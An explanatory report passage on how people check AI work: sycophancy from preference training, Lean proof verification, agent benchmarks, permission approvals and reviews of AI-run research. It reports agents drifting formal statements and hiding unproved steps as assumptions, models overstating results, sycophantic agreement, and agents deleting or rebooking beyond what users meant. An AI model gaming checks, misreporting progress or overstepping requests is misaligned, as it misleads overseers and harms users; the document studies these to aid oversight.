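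Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and other research supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more common. However, these results describe the model's language and don't measure how many errors readers missed. Zhu and colleagues studied the question more directly and found that error verifiability fell after preference training, but their raters were mostly small AI models.

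### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by confirming a mistaken calculation. Such errors are especially hard to notice because they match what the reader already believes, so checking whether the answer seems plausible won't reveal them.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI, the model had started to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

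Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because a trial with a small number of users had gone well and it had no specific test for sycophancy. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to please users will do well on those measures, so they were a poor way to detect the problem. This is OpenAI's own early account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

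Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (M_agree / M_correct).

Here M_agree is the average of e^(βr) over the answers that agree with the user, M_correct is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and β is the strength of the training. Suppose every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7, so a model that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree about 40% of the time afterward. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time will still agree less than 0.3% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where the model already gave both kinds of answer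 fairly often.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On these questions, generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest score made the result more sycophantic. On the other questions, the same procedure made the result more truthful.

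So RLHF can push a model either way, and its overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured that effect in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table compares each model just before and just after preference training. For all three models, this stage used simpler methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, rather than full RLHF.

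| Sycophancy before → after preference training | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flattering or sparing the user when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. The largest later increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3 trained on tasks with checkable answers and its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points.

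This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy, but human approval could still contribute to it. Stronger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so small models may have learned sycophancy from them. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence. In the preference data, the answers that raters or AI judges preferred were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, based on the models' internal activity.

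Not every kind of sycophancy produces an error. A model that abandons a correct dose is wrong, but it may not be wrong to share a user's view on a philosophical question. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise research on sycophancy and deception for unclear concepts like this and for weak tests of what causes the behaviour.

### Hints and objections in newer models

Models from 2026 are still sycophantic, some much more than others. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found less sycophancy in Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning than in GPT-5.4 mini's or Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to be too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Overcorrection can also cause errors, because a model that objects too readily can talk reviewers out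 of a right answer.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested what happens when a user adds a wrong suggestion to a probability problem, in the form "My take: In my opinion the right answer is...". Average performance fell by 7%, 11% and 34% for three ways of presenting the suggestion, relative to the same problems without it. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which were among the best at the original problems, did much worse when the wrong answer came with a convincing justification written by a model. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

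A reviewer who asks a model to check an answer should leave out their own guess and any argument an earlier AI gave for the answer. If the prompt shows which answer the reviewer expects, the model's agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

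## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to check?

A proof assistant accepts an argument only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so a convincing but flawed argument can't mislead it as it can human raters and language models. Lean, the proof assistant that checked the solved conjectures in the study by Khaitan and colleagues, is a programming language for writing both mathematical statements and their proofs.

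### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user starts with a formal statement, which is a claim in a language that proof-checking software can process. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) begins with the simple statement that if a real number ρ is less than 1, then 1 − ρ is greater than 0.

```
example (ρ : ℝ) (h : ρ < 1) : 0 < 1 - ρ := by
  linarith
```

The brackets introduce the number ρ and an assumption, h, that it is below 1. The claim comes next, and the proof follows `:= by`. Here the proof is a single command, `linarith`, which tries to prove the claim using simple algebra with inequalities. Longer proofs use many commands and cite theorems from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and results.

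The commands only construct a proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks step by step, regardless of who or what wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small and many people have examined it. A project can also check its proof with a second, independent version of the kernel.

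An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing `sorry`, which stands in for any missing proof and triggers a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by the results it cites. If any of these proofs has a gap, the list includes `sorryAx`. For a finished theorem, the list normally contains at most three standard axioms, which allow mathematicians to treat logically equivalent statements as equal, to choose an element from any nonempty collection, and to treat equivalent objects as one.

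The axiom list leaves out assumptions that are part of the statement, such as h above, so a reviewer has to read those separately. In the conjecture study, the proofs for the harder problems assume some geometric facts because Mathlib doesn't yet cover the theory behind them. Khaitan and colleagues name each of these facts in the Lean file, so a geometer can judge whether the fact is true without reading the proof.

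### A true statement that misses the claim

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that 8,633 is not a prime number, and the model returns this:

```
theorem not_prime : ∃ a b : ℕ, a * b = 8633 :=
  ⟨1, 8633, by norm_num⟩
```

The statement is that there are whole numbers a and b whose product is 8,633. Lean accepts the proof, and the axiom list shows no gap. But the two factors are 1 and 8,633. Every whole number has factors like these, including the primes, so the theorem does nothing to show that 8,633 isn't prime. Its name suggests otherwise, but the name has no effect on what Lean checks. The intended statement requires both factors to be greater than 1:

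```
theorem not_prime_fixed : ∃ a b : ℕ, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8633 :=
  ⟨89, 97, by norm_num⟩
```

A reviewer who doesn't understand the proof can still find this mistake by trying a case where the claim should fail. If the reviewer replaces 8,633 with the prime 97, the flawed statement is still true, but the corrected one is false.

A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no even prime is greater than 2. Lean's conventions can also surprise mathematicians. Mejari and colleagues point out that dividing any real number by zero gives 0 in Lean. So "some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is a theorem there, with x = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics.

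Two of the answers that Khaitan and colleagues excluded had exploited missing conditions in this way. One conjecture concerned a function f of two variables and an equation with a parameter a. It claimed that, under certain conditions, only quadratic functions solve the equation if a lies outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3. To form the equation, one takes the determinant of the matrix of f's second derivatives, raises it to the power a, and requires a combination of the second derivatives of the result to be zero. The model chose a = 0. The determinant to the power 0 is 1, and the derivatives of a constant are zero, so the equation becomes 0 = 0 and places no restriction on f. The function

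f(x, y) = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴

therefore satisfies it, and the x⁴ makes it a counterexample. Lean correctly certified that the written statement was false, but the mathematicians who posed the problem were interested in other values of a. In the other case, the question omitted a requirement that a geometric object have whole-number weights, and the model built a counterexample with fractional ones.

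### Two million lines that nobody reads

Lean checks the proof itself, which can be enormous, so people don't have to. Chow, Liao and Qin (2026), in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, describe a project of 1,945,081 lines, developed with AI agents. Richard Hamilton's 1982 theorem states that if a finite three-dimensional space without edges has positive curvature in a certain sense, it can also take a shape with the same positive curvature everywhere. Chow and colleagues say that reading all the lines would be neither realistic nor meaningful as a test of the proof. They rely on the kernel and the axiom list to check the proof, and on people to check the definitions and the theorem's statement.

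They also describe what the kernel can't detect. It correctly accepts a proof that P implies P, so it won't flag a complicated assumption that already contains the conclusion in a less obvious form. A definition of "Ricci flow", the process at the centre of Hamilton's argument, could also be weaker than the one mathematicians use. The team therefore checked, for example, that its theorem on the existence of Ricci flows didn't assume that one exists. The team now also has an AI agent try to refute important new statements by looking for extreme cases and missing conditions. A counterexample shows that a statement needs changing, but the statement may still be wrong if the agent finds none.

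People still have to check the theorem's statement and its definitions, and the work this takes hardly depends on the length of the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The final theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone who learned a little Lean could check that statement in minutes. Hamilton's theorem took less than a sixth as many lines, but its statement uses formal definitions of curved spaces and several kinds of curvature that an expert has to review.

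### How two projects reviewed their statements

Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, that any finite three-dimensional space without edges is equivalent to the three-dimensional sphere if every loop in the space can shrink to a point. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean proof of about 3.2 million lines. The main phase of the work took a little over two weeks, and AI subscriptions and servers cost about $25,000.

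The team divided the argument into 90 milestones, each with a Lean statement and the definitions it needed. Mathematicians reviewed these statements before or while agents worked on the proofs. In an earlier attempt, they had reviewed the code afterwards, too late for their comments to guide the work. In one pass, reviewers compared each written statement with the mathematical sources and with how later steps would use it. In the other, they inspected the statement after Lean had filled in everything the code left implicit, because the implicit parts can contain unintended assumptions. Agents could report a problem with an agreed statement but could not change the statement.

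One review found a missing assumption in a step that compares two loops. The step needed a surface joining the loops, but such a surface was not guaranteed to exist just because both loops wound around a circle equally often. Mistakes like this would have had agents trying to prove unprovable or useless statements, but they could not have made the final theorem false, because the kernel checks the whole proof. To trust the result, people need to check the final statement. The team wrote that statement separately, using only definitions from Mathlib, and a program called Comparator confirmed that the proved theorem matched it, so a person can review the statement without opening the project's own code.

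Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, formalised a central part of the proof of MIP\* = RE. This quantum computing theorem is about which problems a referee can settle by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. The part they formalised concerns a test of whether the provers' answers come from a single polynomial. AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the formalisation.

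When a proof was hard, agents sometimes changed the statement, which Lu and colleagues call statement drift. One lemma was supposed to produce operators close to a given quantum measurement. An early Lean version accepted a trivial operator on an unrelated space, so it was easy to prove and useless for the next step. The paper also equates two different expressions, but a draft defined one as the other, which left nothing to prove. Another draft assumed the existence of the object the lemma was meant to construct.

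Counting the gaps in the proof understated how much work remained. At the end of April 2026, only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`, which marks a missing proof, but 114 of the 283 statements linked to the project's plan were not fully formalised. The count was low partly because agents had moved unproved steps into the assumptions. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of gaps rose from one to ten. The team later added software that flags assumptions that repeat a theorem's conclusion.

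A mismatch between the Lean statement and the paper doesn't show which one is wrong. The project recorded 25 notes on such mismatches, and people decided in each case whether to correct the paper, repair the Lean code or change nothing. Some errors were in the published proof, which required a number k to be only at least md, where m and d describe the polynomial, although a later step works only if k is at least 400md. The printed conditions also allowed k to be zero. Finally, one of the original paper's authors and the team compared the main Lean theorem with the published one and traced its definitions down to Lean's basic terms.

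### Back-translation

Most researchers can't read Lean well enough to check whether a formal statement means the same as the original. *ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026) proposes back-translation as a substitute. ECONCSLIB is a Lean library for research on economics and computation, with 20 fully formalised papers and nearly a million lines of code. For each paper, a short file contains only the definitions and theorem statements. A language model that hasn't seen the paper translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical language, and another model judges whether the translation means the same as the paper's original statement.

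Both models can make the same mistake. A translator might render the flawed theorem about 8,633 as "8,633 is a product of two whole numbers", and a judge might take this to mean that 8,633 isn't prime. Garg warns that the same agent writes the Lean code and does the judging, so errors in the two tasks may be correlated. People can compare the texts on a dashboard, but Garg says they have done so only sparsely. A specialist who doesn't know Lean can do the comparison in the judge's place, which removes one source of shared error, but the specialist still depends on the model's translation.

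Definitions are harder to check this way. If a theorem uses a library definition called `JensenConvex`, the word "convex" will probably appear in the translation even if the definition is wrong. Someone has to check the definition itself, ideally once for everyone who uses the library. Garg is unsure whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between uncertain options, matches what researchers mean by the term.

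Back-translation catches some errors. Khaitan and colleagues told the translating model to reproduce any oddities in the Lean statement instead of repairing them. In a draft, their judge found that one theorem was missing the condition that the weights were not whole numbers, and that another was missing a change of scale, without which one of its assumptions would have been empty. Both needed correction. But the judge approved all 13 final pairs, including those for the two answers that exploited missing conditions. The Lean statements apparently matched the questions as written, so comparing them couldn't reveal that the questions themselves were at fault.

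### What a human audit adds

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by an internal model, with a written proof and a Lean proof of each main result. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports and notes on the ten chapters. No confirmed major error remained in any main result. However, the audit does not show that people reconstructed all ten proofs. Three chapters had only one report each, some reviewers checked the structure of an argument without redoing its estimates, and the 18 documents may not have come from 18 independent reviewers. The Sienickis organised the project and wrote part of the material, so they were not independent of it.

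The main reservation concerned Chapter 8, on a geometric inequality. One reviewer found no error but asked for major revision because several steps in the written proof were too compressed to verify. Lean has checked a formal proof, so these passages cast little doubt on the formal theorem. But they make it harder for mathematicians to understand why the theorem is true, and someone reading only the manuscript can't confirm it.

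An audit wrongly reported that a formula in Chapter 6 used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The typeset manuscript marked failure with a bar above the symbol, but software extracting text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the formal theorem, the published theorem and the achievement that an announcement describes. Lean checks only the formal theorem. In Chapter 5, for instance, reviewers were satisfied with the proofs but wanted clearer credit for existing methods. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows how a theorem can differ from its headline. The proof concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, but people usually use "the Navier–Stokes problem"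 to mean the case without one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that a review that included comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim was still unfinished that month.

People also have to judge whether a formal proof is useful for anything else. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Claude Code prove a known theorem in algebraic geometry. They wrote the statement themselves using definitions from Mathlib, so the model couldn't make the theorem trivial by inventing its own. The proof had no gaps, but when one of the two, an expert in Lean, reviewed the code for reuse in a library, the reviewer judged only one of the model's 62 new definitions to be well designed. The others worked for this proof but were mostly too narrow or unnecessary for future work, and two weeks of AI revisions did not noticeably improve them.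 This is one expert's opinion of one project, and it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

### Proofs about software

Programs can also have formal statements and proofs. Ordinary tests run a program on particular inputs, whereas a proof can cover all inputs of a given kind. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied formal proof to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines.

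EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, where test programs pass data into the libraries. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

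The guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that these entry points never reach. It also assumes a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor, so it doesn't automatically apply to most laptops and phones, which use other processors. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. But a new version of a library is different code and needs a new proof.

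A proof that a program won't crash doesn't show that its results are right. A payroll program could have such a proof and still pay everyone the wrong wage. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof of correctness than code written by hand, which is reasonable if the proof covers what the user needs. For payroll, someone would first have to state formally what the right wage is, including overtime, tax and unpaid leave. People could then review those rules instead of the code, but if the rules left out the overtime rate for public holidays, a program that also left it out could still have a valid proof.

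## What can reviewers verify when AI does days of work?

Few programs or reports come with a formal proof, so people check them by reading, testing and rerunning them. Checking gets harder as the jobs get longer. An AI agent, a model that can run commands, edit files and search the web over many steps, may work for hours or days before anyone sees the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a test with 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Agents can spend up to 20 hours on each task.

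A longer job gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent takes 200 steps, each step is right 99.5% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result, the chance that the whole job is right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so their odds are better. But when a mistake survives, sampling is a poor way to find it. A reviewer who reads 20 of the 200 steps at random has only a 10% chance of reading the one that is wrong. Sampling works for separate answers because each can be right or wrong on its own, and the reviewer only wants to estimate how many are wrong.

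Errors also carry over into later steps. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations. In one set of linked problems, an agent running the model GLM 5.3 made an early sign error that spread through the rest. Later steps can be valid given the earlier mistake, so a reviewer who starts in the middle may find nothing wrong.

Agents also make decisions that the user never sees. In an example from *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a customer wanted the cheapest economy flights on the following day. An agent working alone looked up the booking and, without asking about the cabin, rebooked the customer in business class because the original ticket was in business. When the agent could ask, it got the booking right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent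 searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent had reported only that the job was cancelled, the user would not have known that it had guessed which one.

Finally, people who do a job themselves learn which choices were close and what they gave up. A reviewer who sees only the finished work has to imagine the alternatives.

### Checking one software change

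The checks on a software change range from running a command to predicting how people will later edit the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy up the warnings in a C++ program. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that puts "warning:" in front of a message and always sends it to standard error, the output channel for reporting problems. It must then use this function everywhere the program prints a warning.

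Compiling and running the program takes a command or two. This catches typing errors and missing files, but a program that runs can still be badly wrong. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had an older model, ChatGPT Codex 5.2, write 20 scripts for a statistics competition from 2016. Each script had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Three scripts didn't run, and five of the other 17 gave extremely wrong estimates because of subtle mistakes, such as weighting the data incorrectly.

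In two of those five, the typical error was more than 100 billion standard deviations, which anyone who looked at the output would question. In nearly all the scripts, the 95% uncertainty ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, so the estimates looked more precise than they were. An analyst working with real data could not see this in the output, because they wouldn't know the true effect.

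The project's existing tests show whether a change has broken something that used to work. They can't test `LOG_WARNING`, because they predate it, so the agent has to add its own. Those tests would be useless if they passed whatever the program did, so FrontierCode, the benchmark that includes this task, also runs them on the old code, where they must fail.

That check is useful but limited. A test that calls `LOG_WARNING` will fail on the old code because the function isn't there, even if the test checks nothing else. And a test of one warning doesn't show that the agent replaced all the others. In this case a reviewer can search the code for any remaining "warning:", but other omissions are harder to search for. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published by Cognition, which makes the benchmark, gives the example of a request that mentions a bug in one part of a program when a related part has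 the same bug. If the agent fixes only the bug mentioned, a reviewer who compares the change only with the request will think it is complete.

A change can pass all these checks and still cause trouble later. Some of the program's warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through `LOG_WARNING` and the others straight to standard error. For now both go to the same place, so the user sees the right text and no test of the program's behaviour can detect a problem. But if a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. FrontierCode treats this as a reason to reject the change. To find the problem, someone has to read the code and think about how others might edit it.

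### Passing tests and being accepted

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how often the people responsible for a program would reject code that passes its tests. METR evaluates AI models, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared program. Maintainers, who look after the program, decide whether to merge the change, or make it part of the official version.

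METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects with automated tests for the solutions. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave the main reason.

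The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

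Some of the refusals were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem, even though it had passed the tests. These changes were mostly small. The human solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, so a reviewer could read every line. That is seldom practical after an agent has worked for days.

The figure of one half may not apply to today's models, which are much stronger. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark because it was "increasingly contaminated" (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), meaning that models may have seen the problems or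 solutions in training. That could inflate the test scores, but it wouldn't explain why maintainers rejected so much of the code that passed.

The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted. They had less information than usual, because the automatic checks that normally run on a new change were not available, and standards may have shifted since the original decisions. Even so, acceptance depends partly on who reviews the change and when, so some of the refused AI changes were probably good enough.

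Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular solution, and these may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked for this by showing maintainers 31 AI changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem, so in this sample they passed bad changes far more often than they rejected good ones.

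### Writing down what a maintainer wants

FrontierCode tries to build maintainers' judgement into an automated grade. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for their own projects and listed the criteria for a good solution. Some criteria are tests, and an AI model judges others, such as readability. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets and how important they are.

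In October 2026, the best models on the new version of the benchmark were Claude Opus 5.5, with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra, with 42.8%. These scores are not acceptance rates. No solution can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met every essential criterion, and the share is higher if any of those attempts lost points on style. The prompts are deliberately short, so an agent has to work out much of what the maintainer wants from the existing code, as an outside contributor would.

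Each task took its developer more than 40 hours, including several rounds of review. That is far more than people spend on an ordinary change, which suggests that much of a maintainer's standard is unwritten. A reviewer who knows the project well can apply that standard without spelling it out, but someone who asked an agent to build a program from scratch doesn't have that knowledge.

Even the solutions that maintainers had accepted had flaws. While preparing the tasks, Cognition found so many overlooked cases that its reference solution now differs from the merged change in 80% of the tasks. In one project, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainer after people had confirmed it. So a maintainer's approval is good evidence that a change fits the project, but weaker evidence that it handles unusual cases correctly.

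### Approving one command at a time

People can supervise an agent as it works instead of reviewing the finished work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier company figure was 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on programming tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

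Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the research on rare targets, in which people missed many more targets when nearly every image was harmless. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, so practice in clicking "approve" may not explain the whole drop.

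The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people at work might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check for most users. Still, the catch rate was only 13.6%, and even if people at work did three times as well, they would miss more than half. Many users had already stopped approving every command individually. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands through without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests.

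People were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented before starting work. Some of these rejections probably didn't catch an error, because the user had changed their mind or wanted a different approach. But a plan is easier to judge than a single command out of context, because it describes the job in terms the user understands, and the user already has an opinion about what the job is. Anthropic reports that an agent asked to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program) also tried to delete the ones on the shared server. The command would have looked like what the user had asked for, and the user would have had to know which branches it matched to see that it went too far.

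Fewer interruptions also mean more finished work to review. Anthropic reports that people at its business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests, but doesn't specify whether that's more than they did before or more than other people do. If nobody examines the individual commands, whoever reviews the finished change has to catch whatever the automated check misses.

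### Reviewing AI-run research

Research has no equivalent of a test suite for its conclusions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used unusually well-informed reviewers. The study gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

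They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misreported data in the logs. One script in each project reproduced all its results, so a reviewer who reran everything would have got the same numbers and might have taken this as confirmation.

The problem was with the agent's conclusions. In one project, the agent studied how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Six failures are weak evidence about the signals the agent didn't try. In the other project, on the personalities that language models adopt, the agent chose the five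 main traits by hand, and the reviewer saw no principle behind the choice.

These weaknesses began in the first hours of the work. The agent in the personality project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent the rest of their six days on experiments and revisions that couldn't repair the design.

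The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. One pointed out that a negative result from six hand-designed measures doesn't show that no better measure exists. But the reviews listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, which made the papers more accurate but harder to read. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, said the text was so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

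Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, and the AI reviewers had no method of their own to favor. Ordinary peer review would have been a less reliable check. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

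Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) found a different fault. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the models overstated these results in their write-ups. This fault is easier to catch than the one in the projects Kirgis and colleagues studied, because anyone can remeasure the gain and compare it with the human method's. In those projects, the measurements were fine, but only someone who understood the question could see that they didn't support the conclusion.

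### When the answer key is wrong

In those projects the experts knew more than the agents. In *TheoPhysEval*, a model's answers were more accurate than some of the experts' own. Physicists contributed problems from their specialities and worked out the answers in advance. Each answer was a number that was hard to guess, and most of the problems would take a world expert about a day or less to solve.

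GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own calculations, solved 49 of the 50. Its first score was lower because several of its answers didn't match the key. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the physicists who had set these problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each case.

A reviewer who trusted the key would have rejected those right answers. How often this happens depends on the error rates of both sides. Suppose the model is wrong with probability m and the key with probability k, their mistakes are independent, and they never make the same mistake. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

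k(1 − m) / [1 − (1 − k)(1 − m)].

If 5% of the answers in an answer key are wrong and the model is wrong 20% of the time, the model is right in only about 17% of the disagreements. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, it is right in about 71% of them. So as the model improves, a mismatch with the same key goes from usually indicating a model error to usually indicating an error in the key.

The formula leaves out cases where the answer key and the agent are wrong in the same way. Graders seldom re-examine these cases because the answers match. In the physics test, some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the key and the agents may have shared some mistakes. The grading also covered only the final numbers. Getting a hard-to-guess number right is strong evidence of a correct calculation, but a flawed argument can still happen to give the right result.

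Other tests have had faulty answer keys too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that models had nearly solved leading physics benchmarks once experts regraded the answers.

The physicists could settle their disagreements with the model by comparing calculations step by step until they found where they differed. They only had to recognise the error when they saw it, so they didn't need to be better at physics than Astra. But reviewers shouldn't always give way when a strong model objects. Without web access, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly dismissed two of them as impossible to solve. Such a claim comes with no calculation to compare, and a physicist who believed it would have stopped looking for an answer that existed.

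### What people can still check

Some checks, such as rerunning an analysis or running a test suite, take a reviewer about the same effort however large the work is. Others require someone to read and understand the work itself, and people drop these when an agent delivers thousands of lines.

| Property | How a person can check it | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs and gives the reported numbers | Run it again on another computer | That it calculates the right thing |
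| It does what the request says | Write tests before seeing the code, and try unusual inputs | Its behaviour in cases that nobody thought of |
| It fits the rest of the project | Have a maintainer read it | How it will hold up after later changes, especially in parts that nobody read |
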